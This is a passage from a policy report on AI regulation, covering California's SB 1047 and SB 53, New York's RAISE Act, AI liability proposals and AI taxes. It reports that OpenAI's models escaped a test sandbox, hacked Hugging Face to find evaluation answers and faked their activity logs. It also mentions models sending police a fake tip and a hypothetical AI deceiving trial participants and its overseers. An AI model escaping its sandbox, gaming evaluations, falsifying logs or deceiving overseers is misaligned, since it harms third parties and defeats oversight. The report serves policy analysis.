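In other respects, the essay argues, AI is the easier problem. Cutting emissions means rebuilding much of the world's energy system, while the dollar cost of AI safety measures would be trivial by comparison, according to the essay. This is plausible for testing and audits, but much less so for a long slowdown, which would delay whatever medical and economic benefits AI brings. The essay also cites as an advantage that many people in the AI industry admit the danger, which few in the oil industry did for decades. Their warnings have helped put regulation on the agenda, but part of the industry is now funding the campaign against it.

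## State AI laws: from California's vetoed bill to disclosure rules

Congress has not regulated frontier models, but three states have. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a demanding safety bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. All three laws focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The vetoed bill would also have forbidden some releases, required outside audits and let the state sue for damages. The California and New York laws omit those provisions.

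### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the vetoed bill, SB 1047, in early 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A developer had duties at three stages:

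1. Before training a model, it had to protect the model from theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and publish a safety plan.
2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent this. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
3. After that, it had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

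Developers could release a model without a license or official approval, but the attorney general could sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care, the test in negligence law. If a violation caused injury, property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $50 million and then $150 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, and developers could not use contracts to shift this liability to their customers.

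### Amendments and the veto

The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, as did the California Chamber of Commerce, which said it would have stifled innovation. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

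California legislators weakened *SB 1047* to reduce this opposition. An early draft would have created a new regulator with the power to charge fees, but the final bill had a nine-member board instead. In August 2024 the Assembly also removed criminal penalties for false statements and limited the largest fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but other large companies still opposed it. The bill passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

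In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security," because small specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and that it lacked an empirical basis. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he announced the same day that leading AI experts would help the state develop rules. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), one of the bill's sponsors complained that he had ignored the voters.

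### What California and New York enacted

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published in June, the experts recommended an approach they called "trust but verify." Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow that approach. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarize their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their own models. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

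According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 still required outside audits in mid-2025. A later committee analysis describes how legislators dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition. One change instead broadened the bill, lowering the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

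In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite. Legislative leaders won some concessions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and she signed the act in December on the understanding that they would amend it in 2026. The amendment cut the fines by 90% (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*) and dropped the ban. Legislators had already removed outside audits and whistleblower protections (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

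The table uses the amended New York text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish a safety plan and follow it** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ban on unreasonably risky releases** | Yes | No | No |
| **Ability to shut a model down** | Required | Not required | Not required |
| **Yearly outside audit** | Required | Not required | Not required |
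| **Deadline for incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Largest fine** | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Damages** | Yes | No | No |
| **State body** | New board | Existing emergency services office | New office in the financial regulator |

New York's law is stronger than California's in some ways. Its deadline for reporting an incident starts when a developer has good reason to believe that one occurred, while California's starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Large developers pay for New York's new office, which can write further disclosure rules. They must also file a statement of who they are and who owns them before operating a frontier model in the state.

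### Why the second attempt succeeded

The legislature's support hardly changed. The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 30 to 9 and SB 53 by 29 to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*), but the governor vetoed the first and signed the second. His main objection to SB 1047 does not explain why he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. SB 53 also exempts developers with lower revenue from most of its duties, so it gives even less protection against dangerous models from small companies.

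Newsom had asked for evidence, and the experts' report gave him a reason to sign a new bill, but it did not determine what the bill contained. MultiState notes that the report recommended third-party audits, which legislators in both California and New York left out. Hochul relied more on California's wording than on any study of her own.

Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 "codifies" voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies that already published safety plans had little more to do to meet its disclosure rules. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published such plans before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would also have required them. Existing practice therefore helps explain which provisions survived, but not why Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second.

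The politics had also changed by December 2025. President Trump was trying to stop state AI laws, so Hochul could present her signature as a response to him. In a post on X reported by Route Fifty, she wrote that she cared about protecting people from AI and the federal government did not, but that would have been an equally good reason to sign the stronger version.

The most convincing explanation for SB 53's passage is that it cost companies less than the vetoed bill would have. Legislators removed the provisions that could delay a release, let outsiders check a company's work or lead to large payments. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of its duties. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Meta called it a step in the right direction, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's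 dangers*. The evidence for this explanation is limited because the lower cost, the report and the political changes all came at about the same time.

### A hack that the law did not cover

The first serious test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026. During an OpenAI evaluation of its models' hacking ability, the models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the evaluation's answers. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the incident public. A state official told an Assembly hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

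The law requires reports of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe. It also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the law's wording is less clear. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, not their honesty, and outside investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

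Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. An auditor might also have examined OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators OpenAI let in had to agree not to assess how well those safeguards had worked. Nobody can know whether an audit would have found the weakness in time.

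Little is known about how well companies comply with the rest of SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying." The public cannot request the incident reports that companies file (CalMatters, 2025), and the state will publish its first anonymized summary of them in 2027.

Enforcement has begun with one company, OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued in November, accusing the company of obstructing state investigations and lacking proper safeguards (Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026)). The suit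 alone doesn't show that SB 53 works, because an attorney general can also sue under older, broader laws.

### Preemption as a bargaining chip

State laws give supporters of regulation something to trade in Congress. Suppose state rules cost a developer $50 million a year and a federal law would cost it $30 million. The developer may support the federal law if it overrides the state rules, since that would save $20 million a year, but will probably oppose it if it adds to them. The developer would benefit most if Congress overrode the state rules and put nothing in their place.

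In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Eight days later, Senator Scott Wiener announced the expanded SB 53 (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). In December, Trump tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened states' federal broadband money (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later.

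In June 2026 a bipartisan draft in Congress again proposed a trade that would preempt state laws as part of a wider federal law. The main bills since then would leave stronger state laws in force. One likely reason is that the summer's incidents made regulation more popular in Congress, so its supporters had less need to offer companies concessions. None of these bills has passed, and preemption could return in the final negotiations.

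The California and New York laws both let officials accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least as strict. This would spare developers duplicate reports, but it would not protect the state rules if Congress overrode them with something weaker.

### First step or substitute

Supporters of disclosure laws see them as preparation for stronger rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 "a critical first step." They argue that acting too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting leaves the public exposed. Disclosure can produce evidence in the meantime and give the state practice in checking companies' claims. New York's office could build expertise in this, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend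 each year whether to update SB 53's definitions.

Others want the law to stay narrow. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment and for basing rules on demonstrated risks.

Critics fear that a weak law will relieve the pressure for a strong one. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that SB 53 requires companies to disclose their intentions but does not verify what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes a similar complaint and quotes Newsom's comment that the bill "does a little, not enough." Newsom's office has already provided one small example of the effect these critics fear. When Mission Local asked about the veto after the OpenAI hack, a spokesperson replied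 that the question ignored SB 53.

SB 53 may also encourage companies to promise less. A developer can be fined for breaking its own safety plan, so a vague plan is legally safer than a strict one. The developer can also weaken its plan at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. The law does little to prevent such changes, though it did not necessarily cause these.

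So far, events in California fit the first reading better. After the hack, OpenAI's leaders called for a stronger SB 53. On December 7, 2026, Bonta and state senator Josh Becker presented a bill that would add transparency requirements and limit the computing resources developers can use (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Wiener had predicted early in the year that audits could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*).

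The push for stronger rules comes more from the hack than from anything the state learned through SB 53. In climate policy, early subsidies were meant to create industries that would lobby for the next step. Mandatory audits might have created a similar lobby among auditors, but legislators removed them. Going step by step also takes time. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. If Congress made SB 53's requirements the national maximum, California could not take the next step.

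## Liability for harm caused by AI

California left damages out of its AI law, but injured people can still sue under tort law, the much older law on wrongful harm, and some already have. Liability also has supporters in Washington who otherwise disagree about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate," as Stanciuc reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). Members of both parties have since written bills to make developers liable, though Bessent thinks they already are under existing law.

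### What a court would ask

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is the best-known academic advocate of AI liability. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he argues that negligence law would demand too little of developers because courts ask narrow questions about care. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It does not ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

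Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of causing a $2 billion accident, and an untried safety method that costs $30 million would lower the chance to 2 percent, reducing the expected harm from $100 million to $40 million. Under strict liability, the developer gains by spending $30 million to avoid $60 million in expected damages. Under negligence, a court is unlikely to call a developer careless for not using a method that nobody else uses. The developer would probably owe nothing either way, so it has little financial reason to try the method. This difference between the two rules matters more for AI than for cars, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

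Liability also avoids the measurement problem that a tax on AI risk would face. Weil argues that a victim of AI can often identify the system that did the harm, unlike a flood victim, who cannot trace the damage to one power plant's emissions. People do not have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, because a developer whose models prove safe will pay little.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give liability a smaller role. They see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists, and they worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes but collects only part of the benefit may build too little. Weil would rather subsidize the benefits directly than let others pay for developers' accidents.

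### Developers that cannot pay

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, an expected cost of $1 billion. A developer with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected cost is only $100 million. It would not spend $300 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though doing so would leave society $700 million better off. If the accident happened, the victims would bear the other $90 billion. A richer company could create the same problem by placing its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

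Limited assets also weaken the case for strict liability. Suppose a developer with limited assets expects to pay $100 million for accidents under strict liability, and a well-known precaution costing $60 million would halve the chance of an accident. The precaution would reduce the expected payment by only $50 million, so the developer wouldn't take it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it would spend the $60 million to avoid the full $100 million. Shavell made this point about insolvent firms in 1986. Negligence can therefore be better at getting a developer with limited assets to take established precautions, though strict liability is better at encouraging untried methods.

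### Charging for a disaster in advance

In an earlier article, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes limited harm that could easily have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

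Under current law, courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of AI accidents could seldom prove. Weil notes that state courts or legislatures could relax this requirement. The size of the award is a harder problem. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution would rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and Weil's example requires 200 times. At nine times, the participants would receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 percent of the $2 billion risk.

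Near misses must also happen often enough. If only one in ten equally risky systems led to a lawsuit over a near miss, a developer could expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. Courts could multiply the award by ten, to $20 billion, but a developer with $10 billion could not pay it. Weil accepts that the method works poorly if near misses are unlikely, or if developers find ways to prevent small accidents without making large ones less likely.

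Weil's second proposal is compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for more dangerous models. If the developer with $10 billion in assets had to insure against the full $100 billion, an insurer would charge at least $1 billion. It would charge far less once the developer removed the risk, so the $300 million precaution would pay for itself. The developer would also pay when it released the model instead of years later, and the insurer, a cautious outsider, would have examined the risk first.

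A developer without an insurer or enough capital of its own could not release its model. Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation. It would resemble licensing, with an insurer rather than an official approving the release. But insurers may not offer the coverage. A $100 billion claim would be about as large as all insurance payments for Hurricane Katrina, adjusted for inflation, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to use in setting a price. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. A legislature could require less coverage, but a $20 billion policy would cost only about $200 million, so the $300 million precaution would again look too expensive to the developer.

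### Proof, measurement and delay

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, make it harder to establish who is at fault. In another of Weil's examples, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks, and the user could not have known. To win a lawsuit against the developer, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible.

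Weil helped design a 2025 Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to close this gap. The developer would have to pay if victims showed that the agent's conduct would be wrongful if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. For wrongs that require intent, such as fraud, a court would presume the AI had intent if it would infer intent from the same behavior in a person, unless the developer proved otherwise. The bill did not pass that year. Even under the bill, victims would have needed evidence of what the agent did, which is hard to get if agents fake their activity logs, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face hack.

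Measuring the risk of a catastrophe is even harder. If the true chance in the clinical trial example were 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the developer would pay $1.8 billion too much. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least has an actual failure to study. That is a fair point, since regulators must act earlier. But a regulator can require a safety test without putting a dollar figure on the risk, so an error in the estimate does less damage.

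Courts are also slow. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994. The Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million in 2008, 19 years after the spill. An AI developer may replace its models several times in a year. Weil responds that the expectation of paying damages changes a company's behavior, and that legislatures should therefore set the rules early instead of leaving them to judges.

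Liability cannot cover every harm. A large enough catastrophe could destroy the legal system that would have to compensate its victims. Other harms are too indirect for courts to assign liability. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI, under pressure from the new competition, rushes out a system that hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay for that. American courts also have little power over developers abroad. Weil would use direct regulation for some of these cases, which brings the proposal closer to Shavell's conclusion that liability and regulation work better together.

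### Two European directives

On September 28, 2022, the European Commission proposed two laws that would make it easier to get compensation for harm caused by AI. One became law, and the Commission withdrew the other in 2025.

| | Revised Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of liability** | Strict liability for defective products, including software | Negligence and other fault under national law |
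| **Earlier EU law** | A directive from 1985 | None |
| **Who could claim** | Individuals, for death, injury, damaged property or lost data | Anyone with a claim under national law, including companies |
| **Help with proof** | Courts can order disclosure, and can presume a defect or its role in the harm when a case is too complex to prove | Courts could order disclosure about high-risk AI and presume that a company's fault caused the AI's behavior |
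| **Result** | Became law in 2024, covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 | Withdrawn |

The revised directive is less strict than Weil's version of strict liability. Claimants need not prove carelessness, but they must normally prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. In most EU countries, a manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defense that could often help AI developers.

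The two proposals probably had different results because the first updated a law that companies had lived with since 1985. Companies already insured against product claims, so adding software to the law changed little for them. The European Parliament approved the revision by 543 votes to 6. Cost to companies does not explain the difference well, because the strict liability measure passed while the milder, fault-based one failed.

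Two other European proposals count against this explanation, because they show that having an earlier law to update was neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption. The AI Act created a new system of regulation and passed in 2024. A proposed regulation on electronic privacy would have replaced a 2002 directive, but in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, in the same plan that dropped the AI Liability Directive.

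Timing explains the results at least as well. Negotiators agreed on the product liability revision in December 2023. They left the AI Liability Directive until the AI Act was finished, and by then the Commission had made cutting regulation a priority. The Commission withdrew the directive, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Technology companies and insurers had argued that the AI Act and the revised product liability rules made a third law unnecessary. Axel Voss, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the directive, opposed the withdrawal and blamed industry lobbying. Updating an old law probably helped mainly by making the product liability revision quick to negotiate, and the revision's success then gave opponents an argument against the directive.

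The revised directive would not have helped Hugging Face in the 2026 hacks, because only individuals can claim under it and the models that attacked the company were still in testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a European liability law, including from Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament. It also describes a growing debate about harm done before a product is released.

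### Competing bills in Congress

Congress has several liability proposals, and one of them would protect developers from lawsuits.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RISE Act** (June 2025) | Lummis (Republican) | Protects developers from some suits when professionals use their AI | Introduced |
| **AI LEAD Act** (September 2025) | Durbin (Democrat), Hawley (Republican) | Treats AI systems as products | Introduced |
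| **AI Agent Accountability Act** (autumn 2026) | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Liability for hacking if a developer did not set reasonable limits | Introduced |
| **CLAIM Act** (October 2026) | Trahan (Democrat) | Liability to third parties even after reasonable care | Draft |
| **SAFE AI Act** (late 2026) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

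The AI LEAD Act would let people bring product liability claims over AI systems, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley. In *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the law firm Leake & Andersson explains how this could make claims easier to prove. A court could infer that a defect caused the harm, without evidence of a specific defect, if such incidents ordinarily result from a defect and nothing else fully explains the incident. A supporter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee compared inaction on AI to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from suits over what their users post.

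The October bills differ on negligence. Suppose a developer installs every reasonable safeguard, but its agent still breaks into a hospital's computers. The hospital could recover its losses from the developer under Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It would probably get nothing from the developer under the Hawley-Murphy bill. But that bill is harsher in that it provides for criminal as well as civil liability, and it also covers businesses that operate agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

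Most of the SAFE AI Act concerns testing and approval, but it also includes what *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls an ambitious liability regime. The bill's sponsors have not made liability a selling point. Their November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promoted civil penalties and outside checks but did not mention compensation for victims. Compensation grows with the harm, so it may cost a developer much more than a penalty for breaking a rule, which can apply even if nobody gets hurt.

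The Trump administration is the main political obstacle to new liability laws, even though it praises liability. Bessent and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing, a White House task force warned developers to report such incidents and repair the harm. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt current law is strong enough. For example, the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. If the experts are right, relying on existing law would give developers part of the protection of a shield law.

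Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would offer such protection openly. It covers AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work, if the developer publishes certain information about the system. The professional would remain responsible to the patient or client. NBC News reported that the bill gives no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct, and that Lummis's office said outdated liability rules discourage innovation. The AI LEAD Act would instead increase developers' liability.

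Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas objects specifically to state liability rules. He argues that differences between states would burden smaller developers, and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply the rules consistently. Weil replies that under strict liability a company's only task is to avoid causing harm, which is the same in every state. His reply holds better for how companies engineer their systems than for the lawsuits they face, because states can still differ on who may sue and for how much. According to Mondaq, one Senate draft tried to satisfy both sides by combining broad liability for developers with preemption of state AI rules.

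Liability bills have some political advantages over a tax. They add no charge that households would see, and plaintiffs' lawyers, who usually take a share of the damages, are an organized group with a reason to defend them. Those lawyers also give many Republicans a reason to distrust the idea. Any bill that does not pass by January 3, 2027, lapses and must be reintroduced in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Durbin and Lummis are leaving the Senate, so the AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will each need a new lead sponsor.

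### Lawsuits under existing law

Courts can extend liability without waiting for Congress. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the Constitution protected its chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage of the case and let Garcia sue over the app's design as she could over a defective product. The AI LEAD Act would establish much of this approach nationally.

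The companies in the case agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling and other judges need not follow it. A developer that expects to lose has a reason to settle before a case sets a precedent, and such settlements slow the development of the law. Another family sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused ChatGPT.

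Both suits concern people who used a chatbot themselves. Users can switch to a safer product, but victims of an attack by someone else's agent cannot protect themselves that way, and they have fewer precedents to rely on. Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, he also wants a new law with heavy fines and payments to victims, which suggests he has limited confidence in existing laws.

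If courts extend liability, the industry will need new legislation to reverse it. Supporters could then preserve liability by blocking that legislation, as voters in Washington State kept a carbon price by rejecting its repeal.

### Caps for nuclear plants and oil tankers

Congress has twice passed major liability laws for industries that could cause disasters. In the 1950s, American companies were unwilling to build nuclear power plants without protection from lawsuits. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, while a 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could do $7 billion of property damage. The Price-Anderson Act, passed the same year, required operators to buy the available insurance, added $500 million of government coverage, and capped total liability at $560 million, or 8 percent of the estimated damage.

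The Price-Anderson Act, which caps nuclear operators' liability for accidents, has lasted almost 70 years. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share of compensation with a pool that all reactor owners must pay into after an accident, and about $16 billion in total is now available. In 2024 Congress extended the act to 2065. Operators gain a great deal from the cap, and the public would notice its cost only after a catastrophe.

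Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest the act as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that a cap removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the public can accept the remaining risk, but that nobody has comparable knowledge about advanced AI. Congress also has less reason to offer AI developers a cap, because they are already investing hundreds of billions of dollars without one. That could change if the law required developers to carry insurance and insurers refused to sell it.

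Congress argued for about 15 years over oil spill liability, largely about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. It passed the Oil Pollution Act only after the Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil. The vote, in August 1990, was unanimous in both houses. The act made shipowners strictly liable, required them to prove they could pay, and left stricter state laws in force. It also capped liability for large ships at $1,200 per gross ton, or roughly $114 million for a tanker the size of the Exxon Valdez. Exxon spent about $2 billion on the cleanup. The cap does not apply when a spill results from gross negligence or a violation of federal safety rules.

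Shipowners' traditional insurers refused to provide the required guarantees, and some people in the industry warned that oil deliveries would stop. New insurers provided the guarantees instead, and deliveries continued. This is mildly encouraging for compulsory AI insurance, although the new insurers had decades of spill records and a cap on liability.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 changed the law much less than the Exxon Valdez spill had, even though it killed 11 workers and spilled far more oil. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped damages for offshore rigs, other than cleanup costs, at $75 million, and bills to raise or abolish this cap failed in the Senate. BP had promised to pay all legitimate claims regardless of the cap, which made the change seem less urgent. An AI developer that compensated its victims quickly could weaken the case for a liability law in the same way.

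## Taxes on AI computing, tokens and data centers

Liability makes AI developers pay only after their systems have caused harm that someone can prove, whereas a tax would collect money from the industry every year, whether or not anything went wrong. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from a fee on the water data centers use to public ownership of AI companies. Members of Congress proposed at least six such measures in 2026 and passed none, while Virginia enacted a tax on data centers' electricity.

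AI companies pay little federal income tax. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI owe none because they are not profitable, and that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on work, so the government could lose revenue if AI replaced many workers, even while the economy grew.

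### Six things to tax

A tax's base is whatever the government measures to calculate the bill. It determines who pays and what they can do to pay less.

| Tax base | Who pays first | Likely response | Harm it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Developers of large models | Smaller or more efficient training runs | Catastrophic risk, loosely |
| **Tokens sold** | Companies that sell AI services | Higher prices and less use of AI | Job loss, loosely |
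| **Data center assets** | Owners of buildings and servers | Less construction, or construction elsewhere | Pressure on land and local services |
| **Electricity** | Data center operators | More efficient chips and cooling | Strain on the grid, and pollution where power comes from fossil fuels |
| **Revenue** | Developers or data center operators | Higher prices, or selling AI as part of other products | No particular harm |
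| **Company shares** | Existing shareholders | Staying below the size threshold | Concentrated wealth |

If a developer passed a 3 percent tax on to its customers in full, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by 60 cents a month, or about $7 a year. That is far less than Washington's carbon measures would have cost.

A tax on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, would track catastrophic risk most closely because the most capable models usually need the most computing. But a developer that repeated a training run to fix a safety problem would pay the tax twice, and one that learned to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing would pay half as much. None of the main proposals of 2026 would tax training compute.

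Electricity is much easier to tax. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that utilities already meter what data centers use. But a meter cannot separate AI from other computing, and even in principle it is unclear whether some computing counts as AI, such as a web search that produces data for training a model.

### Percentages and fixed charges

Tokens are the small units of text or data that a model processes, and developers usually charge business customers by the million. A token tax could take a percentage of the price or a fixed amount per million tokens. If a cheap model costs $0.50 per million tokens and an expensive one $25, a percentage tax would be 50 times as large on the expensive model, while a fixed tax would be the same on both.

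| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| **Price per million tokens** | $0.50 | $25 |
| **3% tax on revenue** | 1.5 cents | 75 cents |
| **Fixed charge of 30 cents** | 30 cents, or 60% of the price | 30 cents, or 1.2% of the price |

The fixed charge would push customers toward expensive models and fall hardest on the small models least likely to be dangerous. It would also grow relative to prices as AI became cheaper. If both prices fell by 90 percent, the charge would be six times the price of the cheap model.

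A token is not a standard unit either. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) explain in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the model and the language. Under a fixed charge per token, a developer could lower its tax by making each token longer. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose a tax set as a percentage of the price, with separate rates for different families of models.

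### The proposals of 2026

| Sponsor | Proposed charge | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
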